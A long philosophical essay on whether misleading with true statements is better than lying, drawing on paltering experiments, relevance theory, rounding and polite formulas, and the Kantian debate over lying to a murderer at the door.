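Many people feel that misleading someone with a true statement is better than lying. In *What's the Good of Language?*, Berstler describes Judith, who has just tasted her brother Quentin's disgusting cake. She can't bring herself to call it delicious, so she tells him it is the best dessert she has had all week. This is true, because the only other one was a burnt baking experiment. Quentin takes it as a compliment. Judith feels that she has done better than lie, but Berstler finds this puzzling, since either way she would have used words to deliberately give Quentin a false belief.

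The used car is a good test because the stakes are higher and the seller has no kind motive. In one version he talks about the cold morning, and in the other he says the car has never had problems. Everything else is the same, and in both versions the buyer believes him and pays too much.

In a 1997 article, Jonathan Adler took Kant's view to be based on the idea that rational people are responsible for the inferences they draw. The victim of a lie only takes the liar's word, but the victim of a misleading truth draws a mistaken inference himself, so he is partly responsible. On this view, the buyer helped to deceive himself when he inferred from one cold morning that the car was reliable.

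Jonathan Webber's *Liar!* (2013) rejects this argument. Citing Adler himself, Webber points out that people in a conversation are obliged to assume that the other person is cooperating, so the buyer's inference was not optional. He also denies that a victim's partial responsibility for a harm generally makes the harm less bad, since taking a bag from an unlocked car is still theft.

Webber nonetheless thinks that lying is generally worse, because it does more damage to the speaker's credibility. Someone caught in a lie gives people reason to doubt whatever he asserts. He also gives them reason to doubt whatever he implies, because they can work that out only by assuming that he is being cooperative, and a cooperative speaker does not normally assert what he disbelieves. Someone caught misleading people without lying damages only their trust in what he implies. Webber's example is a television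 interview in which Jeremy Paxman asked Michael Howard, a former British Home Secretary, the same yes-or-no question twelve times within two minutes. Howard never said yes, but he would not say no either. Viewers could see that he was trying to mislead them but was unwilling to lie, which may even have made his plain statements more believable.

Suppose the buyer later learns about the breakdowns and has to deal with the same seller again. If the seller only misled him with the cold morning, the buyer can ask bluntly whether the next car has ever failed to start, but a blunt question is useless if the seller lied. Webber concludes that people have good reason to condemn lying more harshly than misleading, because they need to be able to use one another as informants. He uses the same reasoning to rank what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech that disregards whether it is true.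 Someone who asserts things he neither believes nor disbelieves does more damage than a misleader but less than a liar, because others can still trust him not to say what he thinks is false.

This is a good reason to keep a stronger taboo on lying, but it would be little comfort to the buyer, who would have lost the same money to a lie. It also applies only if the misleader would not lie when pressed. Howard showed that he would not by dodging the question twelve times. The car seller has not shown this, and he may have avoided lying only because true statements were enough to fool the buyer.

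Jennifer Saul, in *Just go ahead and lie* (2012), argues that misleading is no better than lying when everything else is equal, except in certain very special contexts. The obvious candidate is a court, where a lawyer can press a witness for a direct answer. As Webber (2023) summarises her case, the two need not differ in intention or outcome, and hardly differ in means, because both exploit the ordinary rules of conversation. In the sale, for example, the seller produces the false belief he wants in both versions, and it is hard to see how his choice of words makes this any better for the buyer. Saul advises someone who feels a need to deceive that he might as well lie. Webber replies that lying is the worst choice, because being caught lying would harm him more than being caught misleading. This is partly advice about prudence, since Webber counts it as an advantage that a person caught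 misleading can still lie successfully later.

Clea Rees goes further than Saul. In *Better lie* (2014), she argues that misleading is generally worse than lying because it exploits more of the hearer's trust. A lying seller needs the buyer only to accept what he asserts. The seller who talks about the cold morning also needs the buyer to work out what he means by it, and the buyer does both because a good partner in conversation is supposed to. Rees holds this extra inference against the seller, whereas Adler's Kantian held it against the buyer. Rees's reading is better when the hearer is obliged to make the inference, as he is when he has asked a question and received an apparent answer. A hearer who is free not to make it, like the people watching Kant pack, bears more of the responsibility. It is less clear that exploiting more of the victim's good will makes a deception worse when he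 ends up with the same false belief and the same bad car.

Berstler agrees with common opinion but thinks that the usual explanations of it fail. Berstler starts from David Lewis's theory that words keep their meanings because people maintain two conventions, truthfulness and trust. A liar benefits from these conventions without doing his share to maintain them, much as a fare-dodger uses a bus service that others pay for. The seller who says that the car has never had problems is therefore unfair to everyone who speaks the language. The seller who talks about the cold morning also does wrong by deceiving the buyer, but he is not unfair in this way. So there is always one extra reason against lying, though it might be small. A critic could answer that people also maintain a practice of giving relevant answers, and that the second seller benefits from it without doing his share.

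Bernard Williams thought that this kind of respect for assertion makes a fetish of it. He argued in *Truth and Truthfulness* that people who rely on what someone says always rely on more than the sentence, because they assume the speaker had some reason for telling them this and not something else. Demanding truthfulness only of the sentence ignores the conversation that gives it its use. The buyer cared about one cold morning only as evidence that the car was reliable.

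Alex Barber, in *Lying, Misleading, and Dishonesty* (2020), suggests that philosophers have been comparing the wrong things, and that the important category is dishonest speech, which covers whatever a speaker communicates insincerely, whether he states it or implies it. In both versions of the car sale, the seller communicates that the car is sound, so he is dishonest in both. The man packing his luggage tries to deceive people, but he communicates nothing to them. Barber's line is in a more sensible place than the one drawn by the rule against lying, but it is harder to find, because people can disagree for a long time about what a speaker was communicating, while the words he used are often on record.

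Saul is therefore right that, for the buyer, the true reply was no better than the false one. Webber's and Berstler's arguments still hold because they are about everyone else, who need to be able to rely on direct answers even from people who mislead in other ways.

### Paltering in negotiations

Schauer and Zeckhauser suspected that palters do more harm in total than lies, because a palter is harder to detect, easier to deny and less likely to be punished, and because there are many more ways to palter about a fact than to lie about it. They had no count of palters or lies. Rogers and colleagues later tried to measure some of what they had conjectured.

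They first surveyed 184 executives on a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. Of these, 52% said they paltered in some or most of their negotiations, and 21% said the same about outright lies. When they paltered, 32% thought they were being honest, compared with 5% when they lied. These figures call for caution because they are self-reported and because three of the paper's co-authors say that Francesca Gino helped collect the data for this survey, though not for the other studies. Their account is on Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page where the co-authors set out who handled which data. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding misconduct in other papers, which she denies. The page does not allege any problem with the survey.

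In an online experiment, 550 people imagined selling the car that would not start. Everyone could tell the truth for a 30% chance of a one-dollar bonus. Half could instead lie for an 80% chance, and the other half could instead use the palter about the cold morning for a 60% chance. Although the palter gave a lower chance of the bonus than the lie, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie. People rated the palter as much more ethical than the lie (4.05 versus 2.12 on a seven-point scale). Nobody had to choose between paltering and lying, so the preference for paltering is inferred from comparing two separate groups.

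A laboratory study tested whether paltering, or deceiving with true statements, helps negotiators. Eighty students played the owner of a piece of land that was worth far more to a commercial developer than to a home builder. Each negotiated face to face with a buyer who secretly worked for the researchers and planned a commercial development. When the sellers asked about the buyers' plans, some buyers told the truth, some lied, and some said that they had only ever developed residential property, which was true. Each seller then privately wrote down the lowest price they would accept.

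| Buyer's answer | Average lowest price accepted | Sellers who thought the plan was commercial | Buyer's honesty, rated after the seller learned the plan (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | $53.6 million | 92% | 5.99 |
| A misleading truth | $46.5 million | 8% | 2.98 |
| A lie | $45.2 million | 3% | 2.32 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie, with no statistically significant differences between those two groups. Before the sellers learned the truth, they trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally. Afterwards, their trust in the palterers and the liars fell sharply.

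These buyers were following a script. In a later study, 98 pairs of real participants negotiated over the same kind of land by online chat, and Rogers and colleagues told the buyers either to palter or to answer honestly. Among pairs who reached a deal, the buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more in the game. But 15% of their negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 2% of the others, and including these failures erased the advantage, with average profits of $10.6 million and $10.5 million. Only eight negotiations failed in total, so the size of this risk is uncertain. A fifth of the buyers told to answer honestly paltered anyway.

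Palterers and their targets judged the same conduct very differently. In the chat study, buyers instructed to palter rated their own honesty at an average of 5.0 out of 7, while the sellers rated it at 2.8. The palterers could point out that their statements were true, while the sellers thought about what those statements had led them to believe. In another experiment, people who imagined paltering about a car's engine rated themselves as less ethical if the buyer had asked about the engine than if they had volunteered the remark. This fits the view that a hearer who has asked a question is owed more than someone who overhears or looks on.

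Rogers and colleagues also asked 155 people to imagine discovering that a buyer had paltered or lied to them. The participants rated the palterer and the liar as almost equally unethical, at 4.49 and 4.45 out of 7. FORRT's *Artful paltering*, an entry in a public register of replications, lists one repeat of this study as a success. The repeat comes from Boyce, Mathur and Frank (2023), *Eleven years of student replication projects*, a collection of 176 replications by graduate students, about half of which succeeded. But the repeated result was the absence of a significant difference, which is weaker evidence than it sounds because the original study was small enough to have missed a real gap of about two-thirds of a point. In both this study and the face-to-face one, people trusted the exposed liar slightly less than the exposed palterer, although the differences could easily be due to chance.

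These results don't refute Webber, because he predicts that people should go on trusting a palterer's direct assertions, and the researchers asked only about trust in general. But the results do suggest that a palterer won't keep a better reputation than a liar.

Undetected palters do harm too, some of it to honest speakers. Schauer and Zeckhauser imagine a society in which 5% of messages are palters. Someone who believes everything will be wrong 5% of the time. Someone who rejects anything suspicious will catch all the palters but also reject a tenth of the true messages, and so be wrong 9.5% of the time, which makes trust the better policy. If palters rise to 10% of messages, believing everything leads to errors 10% of the time and suspicion only 9%. People then have reason to become suspicious, and customers doubt what an honest used-car dealer tells them.

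Schauer and Zeckhauser doubt that heavy penalties would help, since nearly everyone palters sometimes and people are reluctant to ruin someone for doing what they do themselves. They prefer a small penalty, like a parking ticket, that people will actually impose. Gossip can serve as one. One story about a misleading answer does a car dealer little harm, but after the third or fourth, customers will start asking him direct questions or go elsewhere.

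## Inexact and false words that inform

The car seller misled a buyer with true sentences, but people also routinely inform each other with sentences that are not strictly true. Wilson and Sperber (2002) give some ordinary examples in *Truthfulness and Relevance*. Someone says that a lecture starts at five o'clock, although lectures rarely start exactly on the hour. Someone says that Holland is flat, although it has a few hills. Jane, who has a cold, says she needs a Kleenex, although any brand of tissue would do. A rule against saying anything literally false forbids all three remarks, yet none would mislead an ordinary hearer.

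### How hearers get from the words to the message

Grice thought that figurative speech works because the hearer sees that the speaker can't mean the words literally. If a friend calls you a genius and you both know that you aren't one, you look for a related thought she might mean. A metaphor conveys a comparison, an exaggeration conveys something weaker than the words, an understatement conveys something stronger, and irony conveys the opposite. If Bill is a known cheat, "Bill is an honest man" conveys that he isn't honest. Someone who doesn't know Bill may miss the irony and trust him.

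Wilson and Sperber object that nobody hears "the lecture starts at five" as breaking a rule, so nothing prompts the hearer to search for another meaning. They also find Grice undecided about whether an ironic speaker says something false or only "makes as if to say" it. If the speaker only makes as if to say it, he hasn't broken the rule, and Grice has no violation to prompt the hearer's search. This second reading is attractive for a theory of honesty, though, because someone who mockingly calls Bill honest doesn't invite anyone to rely on the words, and so asserts nothing he believes false.

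Wilson and Sperber themselves think that hearers expect relevance, in a technical sense. An utterance is more relevant the more it improves the hearer's knowledge, and less relevant the more effort it takes to understand. If a doctor tells a patient "you have flu", that is more relevant than "you are ill", because the patient can conclude more from it. It is also more relevant than "you have flu or 29 is the square root of 843", which supports the same conclusions but makes the patient do arithmetic first.

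On this theory, hearers consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that is as relevant as they had reason to expect. Suppose Sue is chatting in the street, looks at her watch and says that she must run to the bank. Her friends want to know why she is leaving, so they learn that she has to hurry and never consider whether she will run or just walk fast. A student who hears that the lecture starts at five works out that he should leave the library by 4.45. He could also infer that the lecturer will be speaking by 5.01, which is false, but he has no reason to do so.

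The same remark would mislead a radio technician who has to broadcast the lecture live, because he needs to know what will be happening at 5.01. So truth still matters on Wilson and Sperber's account, but in the conclusions hearers draw.

Sperber and Wilson, in *A Deflationary Account of Metaphors*, place metaphor at one end of a continuum that also includes literal, loose and exaggerated speech, and argue that hearers understand all of it in the same way. If Mary tells an unfit friend that cycling in Holland is a picnic, he concludes that it will be easy and pleasant. The more creative the metaphor, the more the hearer has to supply, and the more responsibility he takes for the result. A dishonest salesman can exploit this by calling an investment a rock, letting his customers decide that they cannot lose money, and later saying he only meant that it was popular with cautious people.

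### Whether a rounded statement is true

Examples like these seem to break David Lewis's convention of truthfulness. He replied that a sentence can be true enough for one conversation but not for another, because standards of precision vary. "France is hexagonal" is true enough for a schoolchild's sketch but not for a mapmaker. On this view, someone who tells a student that the lecture starts at five says something true by the standard in force, so rounding does not break the convention. Lewis also said that people who speak in metaphors are truthful in their language, though not literally truthful.

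Wilson and Sperber raise two objections to explaining loose speech by a relaxed standard of precision. First, a standard that allows a few minutes either way would let a lecture announced for five begin at 4.55, but students who arrived at five would feel misled. The opposite is true of the end of the lecture, since nobody minds leaving early. Second, some loose speech involves no degrees of precision. "Flat" can be more or less exact, but another brand of tissue is not a Kleenex, however relaxed the standard.

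Lewis could meet the first objection by letting the standard depend on what hearers plan to do, but the standard would then do what Wilson and Sperber say relevance does. The second objection is harder to meet. One might say that "Kleenex" has acquired a second meaning, but such meanings develop because people keep using words loosely.

Both sides of this dispute can agree that a speaker should be as precise as the hearer's purpose requires, so the dispute affects how to speak honestly less than one might expect. They disagree about whether an honest person who rounds a number is following a flexible rule of truthfulness or not following such a rule at all.

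### Asking strangers the time

In *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002) tested how people decide when to round. In three experiments in France, a questioner asked strangers in public places for the time. The questioner did not look at the strangers' watches, so the researchers had to estimate how many people rounded. If everyone answered to the minute, a fifth of the answers would still be multiples of five, so they subtracted 20 from the percentage of answers that were multiples of five and divided the result by 80. For instance, if 60% of answers were multiples of five, they would estimate that half of the people had rounded.

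| Experiment | Group | Estimated share who rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Male science students in Paris | Analogue watch | 97% |
| | Digital watch | 57% |
| Shoppers in Lille, all with analogue watches | Simply asked the time | 94% |
| | Asked by someone setting his own watch | 49% |
| Walkers in a Paris park, all with analogue watches | 16 to 30 minutes before the questioner's appointment | 97% |
| | Within 14 minutes of it | 75% |

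The first experiment tested whether people round out of laziness. Rounding is easier than working out the exact minute on an analogue watch, but it takes an extra step on a digital watch, since the wearer could just read out the display. More than half of the students with digital watches still seem to have rounded. Van der Henst and colleagues think these students were making the answer easier for the hearer to use, but some may have been in the habit of giving the time in multiples of five minutes.

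In the second experiment, rounding fell by almost half when the questioner held up a watch and said that it was going wrong. People's distrust of their own watches would not explain that drop, though those who still rounded may have doubted their watches or not wanted to take the trouble. In the third experiment, the questioner mentioned an appointment but never asked for an exact answer. People still rounded less when the appointment was close and a couple of minutes could matter. This drop was fairly small, though unlikely to be due to chance, and the two questioners did not know what the researchers were looking for.

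Van der Henst and colleagues conclude that relevance matters more to speakers than strict truthfulness. A follower of Lewis could accept most of these results, because a person setting a watch raises the standard of precision. It is harder for him to explain why students with digital watches rounded. An exact answer would have been true by any standard and easier to give, so truthfulness alone gave them no reason to round.

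The researchers say that the conclusions a hearer is "entitled to derive" from an honest speaker's words must be true. A stranger who asks the time and hears "ten past three" is entitled to conclude that he will make his half-past-three appointment, but not that his watch is two minutes slow. If he says he is setting his watch, he is entitled to the second conclusion too, and someone who knowingly rounds the time without saying so will mislead him.

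### Simplifying for learners

Scientists also deliberately say things that are untrue. The philosopher Catherine Elgin argues in *True Enough* (2017) that models and idealisations, which she calls felicitous falsehoods, are central to scientific understanding, and that scientists expect to replace them with better models rather than with the plain truth. A review of the book gives the example of astronomers, who may calculate a planet's motion as if all its mass were at a single point. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin goes further and says that scientists ought to leave some features out, because too much information hides the patterns they want to understand.

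An astronomer who treats the Earth as a point doesn't deceive his colleagues, because they know it has a size. A pupil, however, may not realise what the teacher has left out. Elgin gives good reasons to think that a false model can help someone understand the world, but a teacher needs a further reason to let the pupil believe the model is true.

How well a simplification serves a pupil depends largely on what the pupil will learn next. Suppose a class treats the Earth as a point to calculate its orbit, and later studies the tides. Tides occur because the Moon pulls harder on the near side of the Earth than on the far side, so the Earth's size matters. Pupils who knew they had ignored its size can take it into account again, but those who came to believe that size never matters to gravity must first unlearn that.

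Other simplifications discourage a pupil from pursuing a good question. A child asks what three minus five is, and her teacher says that you can't take a bigger number from a smaller one. This rule works for a year or two, then contradicts the lesson on negative numbers. It also implies that there is nothing more to find out. The teacher could have said that the answer isn't one of the numbers the class has learned so far, which is just as simple and is true.

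Warning pupils about a simplification changes what the teacher asserts. If she says "let's pretend the Earth is a point", she does not claim that it is one. The warning helps most if she also explains where the simplification stops working, for example that it works for orbits but not for tides. A teacher who says only that everything is a bit simplified protects herself from criticism without telling pupils which part to doubt. Warnings also take up attention, and too many could hide the pattern the simplification was meant to show. It seems reasonable to give one when a pupil is likely to apply the idea where it fails, or asks whether it is really true. Doctors face much the same choice when they explain an illness to a patient.

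### Formulas that nobody takes literally

Some false sentences inform people because everyone has learned to ignore their literal meaning. Henry Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought that speaking the truth means choosing words that we believe will lead the person we are addressing to believe what we believe. It is not enough that the words would do so in common usage. By this test, a man may sign a letter to someone he considers his inferior as "your obedient servant", or write that he has great pleasure in accepting a tiresome invitation. Sidgwick suspected that such phrases had once deceived people, but he thought it over-scrupulous to refuse to use them once they no longer did.

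One explanation of why these phrases are harmless comes from William Paley. Like Charles Fried, he held that a liar breaks an implied promise. A man who signs himself an obedient servant has not promised to obey anybody. James Henley Thornwell, a nineteenth-century American theologian, quoted Paley's theory and denied that the duty of truthfulness rests on a contract. Whichever of them is right, the signature is not an assertion, because no one who receives such a letter expects the writer to act as a servant.

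A defendant who knows he committed the crime can plead not guilty without lying, because by convention the court treats the plea as a demand that the prosecution prove its case, not as a claim that he is innocent. If he then falsely testifies that he was at home that night, he is lying, because he is asking the jury to believe him.

The servant who says that Madam is not at home relies on a less settled convention. Sidgwick noticed that common sense becomes uncertain when the caller is from the country and may not know the custom. Such a caller believes that Madam is out. If the servant doesn't realise this, he has made an honest mistake. But if the caller asks when Madam will be back, the servant knows that the caller has misunderstood, and he would be telling an ordinary lie if he invented a time.

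William Godwin, the English political philosopher, objected to the practice in the 1790s. In *Of the Mode of Excluding Visitors*, which the website Anarchy Archives reproduces, he argued that the servant himself understands the formula as a lie and has to become a skilled hypocrite to deliver it, adding to the answer when callers question it. Godwin asked whether any of us would be content to say this at the door about our own father or brother. If we would be ashamed to, he thought, we should not make a servant do it.

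This objection is strong where the formula still deceives some callers, as it evidently did in Godwin's day and in Sidgwick's, but the servant needs no talent for hypocrisy where every caller understands it. Godwin's other question, why the servant could not give a plain refusal, is harder to answer. A defender might say that the formula is kinder because Madam sometimes really is out, so the caller cannot be sure that she has turned him away. But then the formula is polite partly because he learns less from it than he would from a plain answer.

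Polite praise is even less settled. Kant asked what to say to an author who wants to know whether you like his work, and left the question open. A contributor to AskPhilosophers infers that Kant was not convinced that one must not lie to the author, since he would otherwise have said so, but Kant may only have found the question difficult. Calling a book "good" differs from signing a letter because an author who longs for approval may take the praise as sincere, though authors who have received a lot of polite praise learn to discount it.

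### The hearer who discounts everything

A speaker who states the exact truth misinforms hearers who discount what they are told. Suppose a shepherd has 80 sheep to move and asks a haulier for a lorry. Customers usually exaggerate, so the haulier takes 20 per cent off every number he hears. If the shepherd says 80, the haulier believes there are 64 sheep and sends a lorry too small to take the other 16. If the shepherd says 100, the haulier correctly believes there are 80.

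Sidgwick's test favours saying 100, since that will give this hearer a true belief. The shepherd also wants a lorry of the right size and pays for one, so he gains nothing at the haulier's expense. If the purpose of honesty is to give people true beliefs, the inflated number serves that purpose, as does the farmer's false answer about the bridge.

But 100 is not a loose way of saying 80. When a stranger says "ten past three", the hearer works out what she means. The haulier understands that the shepherd means 100, and he arrives at 80 because he thinks the shepherd is exaggerating. Wilson and Sperber's theory explains how people work out a speaker's meaning, so it gives no reason to read this claim as one about 80 sheep. If everyone in the trade openly used "100" for 80, the number would be a convention, like the signature on a letter, and the haulier would not care if he learned the whole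 story. As it is, he would take the story as confirmation that shepherds exaggerate.

The shepherd also has to guess the discount. The table shows how many sheep the haulier will believe there are when there are really 80.

| Haulier's discount | If the shepherd says 80 | If the shepherd says 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 100 |
| 10% | 72 | 90 |
| 20% | 64 | 80 |
| 30% | 56 | 70 |
| 40% | 48 | 60 |

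Saying 100 brings the haulier closer to the truth whenever his discount is more than one ninth, so the shepherd's guess at the discount can be rough. The two possible errors differ morally, though. A haulier who hears 80 and believes 64 is misled by his own suspicion, but if he is trusting and hears 100, the shepherd has deceived him with a plain falsehood. Even a correct guess works for only one hearer. If the haulier passes the number on to a ferry company that discounts nothing, the company will keep space for 100 sheep and be as badly informed as the caller from the country.

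Another objection is that the shepherd adds to the distrust that caused his problem. The haulier hears 100, counts 80 sheep and concludes that a fifth was the right amount to take off. He will take a fifth off the next customer's number too, though that customer may have given an exact one. Samuel Johnson, in a passage that the Victorian Web reproduces, repeated Aristotle's remark that what a liar gains is not to be believed when he tells the truth. The haulier already distrusted the shepherd because other people exaggerated, and now the shepherd's own exaggeration gives him another reason to.

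Sidgwick discussed a related argument, that if everyone thought lying acceptable in certain circumstances, nobody would believe the lies told in them, and those lies would become useless. This argument doesn't apply to the inflated number, which works only on someone who doesn't believe it. But nothing keeps the discount at 20 per cent. Customers who want some spare room will say 110, and hauliers who notice will take off more. At a discount of 30 per cent, the shepherd has to say about 114 to convey 80. Economists have modelled this kind of exaggeration formally.

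The shepherd could instead say that he has counted 80 sheep, that he knows customers exaggerate, and that the haulier should take nothing off that number. The haulier may reply that exaggerators say that too. But the shepherd can offer something that would cost an exaggerator money, such as paying for any empty space in a lorry built for 80. If the haulier accepts, he ends up with the right number and a reason to believe the shepherd next time.

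When there is time for that, saying 100 is a poor substitute. It leaves the haulier right about the number of sheep but wrong about what the shepherd believes, unless he has also worked that out in discounting the figure. Saying 100 is easier to defend when the shepherd has one short telephone call, good evidence that the haulier will discount his figure, and no way to prove his count. Even then, he ought to tell the haulier the real number, and why he inflated it, when the lorry arrives.

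## Lies to aggressors and to people with no claim to an answer

The haulier had a good reason to ask how many sheep there were, and the shepherd wanted him to know. But some people ask questions to do harm, like a man who wants to know where a fugitive is hiding so that he can kill her. Most people think it right to lie to him. They disagree about whether honesty permits the lie, requires it, or is outweighed by something more important.

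### Constant's challenge and Kant's reply

The French politician Benjamin Constant argued in *Des réactions politiques* (1796) that the duty to tell the truth would make society impossible if people took it alone and without qualification. As proof, he cited a German philosopher who claimed that it would be a crime to lie to murderers who asked whether the friend they were chasing had taken refuge in our house. Constant thought that rejecting the principle would also destroy society, so he looked for an intermediate principle that would show how to apply it. He reasoned that a duty in one person corresponds to a right in another, so we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and nobody has a right to a truth that harms others.

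Constant called the householder's answer a lie but thought it broke no duty. His position is close to that of Grotius, who would not have called the answer a lie.

Constant did not name the philosopher. According to Allen Wood's introduction to Kant's reply, the 1797 German translation included a note that Constant had meant Kant. Timmermann (2025) points out in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'* that Kant had never defended such an absolute duty in his publications. Kant first did so in his reply, *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797).

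Kant thought that "a right to the truth" made no sense. Whether a statement is true does not depend on anybody's will, so truth is not a possession that we can grant to one person and refuse to another. A speaker does control his truthfulness, or whether he says what he believes. Kant then asked whether a man who cannot avoid answering yes or no may, or even must, speak untruthfully to prevent a crime. He answered that truthfulness in statements one cannot avoid is a duty to everyone, however much harm results.

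Kant granted that the liar does not wrong the murderer, who had no right to force an answer. He thought the liar wrongs mankind, because he does what he can to make people stop believing declarations, and all rights that rest on contracts would then lose their force. Kant allowed no exceptions, and thought that a man who wants to consider possible exceptions before promising to tell the truth is already potentially a liar.

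Kant also held that a liar is responsible, even in court, for all the consequences of his lie, including those he could not have foreseen. Suppose the householder tells the murderer that his friend has gone out, and the friend has in fact slipped away unnoticed. The murderer leaves, meets the friend in the street and kills him. Kant thought a court could justly treat the householder as the cause of this death, because if he had said what he believed, neighbours might have caught the murderer while searching the house. If the householder tells the truth and the murderer finds the friend upstairs, the householder is not legally to blame. Kant called that harm an accident, because the householder was not free to say anything else.

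Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, quotes a similar case from Kant's later ethics. A servant obediently tells a visitor that his master is not at home. The master then sneaks off and commits a crime that a watchman sent to arrest him would have prevented. Kant gave the servant part of the blame. Korsgaard explains that, for Kant, someone who tells another person the facts leaves the decision and the responsibility to him, whereas a liar tries to determine what the other person will do and so becomes responsible for the results.

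This is a good reason to hold liars responsible for the results they intended, but a much weaker reason to hold them responsible for a coincidence. A householder who says "upstairs" to a man with a drawn sword knows what the man will do next, so it seems too convenient to say that the decision is now someone else's.

The argument about contracts is no stronger. If murderers learn that people lie to them about their victims, that gives nobody a new reason to doubt a lease or a bill of sale. Timmermann calls the argument "woefully inadequate philosophically" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the Göttingen theologian Johann David Michaelis.

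*Kant and Lying to the Murderer at the Door* (Varden 2010) defends Kant by arguing that Kant's essay is about law. In his legal philosophy, a lie wrongs a particular person only if it damages her reputation or forms part of a contract, since in other cases she can choose not to believe it. On Varden's reading, Kant was asking how a just state's courts should treat the householder, and his main claim was that they cannot punish someone for telling the truth. Varden adds that the Nazis did not represent a public authority in Kant's sense, so people who hid Jews had no duty not to lie to the Nazis.

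Varden's reading makes the remarks about courts less strange, but it does not address what a good person would say in the householder's place. Kant was at least as strict on that question. Timmermann explains that by the 1790s Kant regarded truthfulness as an absolute duty that speakers owe to themselves. Such a duty does not change with the character of the person asking, so for Kant nothing justifies the lie that would save the friend.

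### Korsgaard's two levels

Kant gave several versions of his basic moral principle and thought they were equivalent. Korsgaard applies two of them to the murderer and gets different answers.

One version of Kant's categorical imperative tells people to act only on policies that they could want everyone to follow. On Korsgaard's reading, an action passes this test if it would still achieve its purpose when everyone in the same situation did it. Borrowing money on a false promise to repay fails, because if everyone did it, nobody would believe the promises. Most lies fail for the same reason. But the test allows a householder to lie to a murderer who comes looking for his victim. The murderer has hidden his plan, so he assumes the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. He would therefore expect the truth even if everyone always lied to murderers. The lie would still work if the householder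 had announced his policy in advance.

Another version of the principle forbids treating anyone's humanity, meaning the capacity to choose for oneself, merely as a means. Korsgaard takes this to rule out any action that the other person could not possibly agree to. Nobody can agree to a lie in this sense, because a lie deceives only someone who doesn't know it is a lie. A lender who sees through a false promise and hands over the money anyway is making a gift, not accepting the promise. On this account, any liar, including one who lies to the murderer, treats the other person's reason like a machine to be operated for the result he wants.

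Korsgaard solves this by giving the two tests different roles. She borrows the idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who separated principles for a just society from principles for conditions that put justice out of reach. The humanity test describes how people should treat one another in ordinary life. If living up to it would make someone a tool of evil, it becomes a goal to work towards, and he may depart from it. The universal-law test still applies even in the worst circumstances. Kant thought about war in a similar way. He held that a nation could defend itself as long as it fought by rules that kept peace possible. Korsgaard prefers her account to a rule that people may lie when the truth would have very bad consequences, because under that rule it is hard to explain why slightly bad consequences should not be enough. Her account also explains why a person can do the right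 thing and still regret that he had to treat someone that way.

This shows only that the householder may lie. Korsgaard argues that he should, because he has a duty to help his friend and because he owes it to himself not to let the murderer use his honesty as a resource. She tests these reasons on the case of a philanthropist who pretends to conduct a survey to find deserving people to give money to. Someone who sees through the survey could lie to get the money, and the universal-law test would permit the lie, since the philanthropist has also hidden his purpose. But neither reason for lying applies here. Korsgaard thinks it would be better to tell the philanthropist that his trick has failed, and perhaps that it was sneaky.

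Korsgaard therefore explains the lie as an override of honesty, although she does not weigh honesty against life on a single scale. The householder tells a real lie that falls short of an ideal of honest dealing, and he tells it mainly because his friend is in danger. Her point about self-respect is more closely related to honesty, because it concerns what an honest person lets others do with his honesty. But the householder could keep his self-respect by saying nothing, if silence would protect his friend, and the lie does not help anyone learn the truth.

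Timmermann doubts that the murderer's own deceit can justify the lie. In older versions of the case, the murderer hides nothing. One writer before Kant described a terrified man who runs into his room, followed by a stranger with a bared sword. If only a deceitful murderer may be lied to, the householder would have to be truthful to this one. Korsgaard anticipates the problem in a note. She thinks the householder should refuse to answer a murderer who announces his plan, but may lie if the murderer uses force to get an answer, because people may resist force with lies. Kant had said much the same in early lectures, where he called such a lie a "weapon of defense". This seems right, but it means the householder's justification is just as good against an open threat and never depended on the murderer lying about his intentions.

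### MacIntyre's single rule

MacIntyre (1994), in *Truthfulness, Lies, and Moral Philosophers*, looked for one rule that would forbid ordinary lies but require lying to an aggressor to protect an innocent person. He traced the dispute over such lies to two traditions. One, which includes Mill, treats a lie mainly as an offence against trust, so a lie that prevents a greater harm can be right. The other, which includes Kant, treats a lie as an offence against truth itself and allows no exceptions. MacIntyre agreed with Kant that moral rules cannot conflict or have exceptions added as needed. He also doubted that anyone could explain how to weigh truthfulness against an innocent life.

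MacIntyre nevertheless rejected Kant's conclusion. He argued that people who refuse on principle to lie or fight usually depend on others who will. The Quakers who governed Pennsylvania in the early eighteenth century would not use violence, so they hired others to defend the colonists for whom they were responsible. MacIntyre also thought that a judgement about a particular case can be firm enough to make us revise a principle.

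MacIntyre's main case is a Dutch housewife during the German occupation. Just before the Nazis arrested her Jewish neighbour and sent her to a death camp, the housewife took in the neighbour's child and promised to act as its parent. When a Nazi official asked whether all the children in her home were her own, she lied. MacIntyre could not avoid concluding that she would otherwise have failed in her duty to the child. He reached the same judgement about a mother in Massachusetts who shot dead a violent former lover when he was threatening her infant's life.

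MacIntyre looked for a principle behind these judgements by asking why people need truthfulness from those around them. He gave three reasons. They need to hear the truth about their own faults and to tell others about theirs, although this is where the temptation to lie is strongest. They need to be able to question their relationships, which is safe only if they trust one another not to lie during a painful argument. They also need a discipline against fantasy, which easily distorts how people see their own lives. A successful liar gains power over the other person that takes away some of her independence and fills the relationship with illusions. For MacIntyre, the evil of lying is that it can corrupt relationships between rational people in this way.

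An aggressor can destroy these relationships too, so somebody is responsible for defending them. MacIntyre therefore proposed that people should be completely truthful in all their relationships, and should lie to aggressors only to protect those truthful relationships, and only when a lie is the least harmful defence that will work. He denied that the provision for aggressors is an exception to the rule. In his view, the housewife upheld in extraordinary circumstances what a truthful person upholds every day.

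If MacIntyre is right, her lie was a departure for honesty's sake. But he also said that she would have had a duty to kill the official if nothing else could have protected the child. She had no such duty, because the Nazis would have taken revenge on the whole community, including the children, and because a convincing lie did less harm. Killing an official is not a way of being truthful, so if the same reason could have required her either to kill him or to lie to him, that reason was the child's safety, and her lie was an override.

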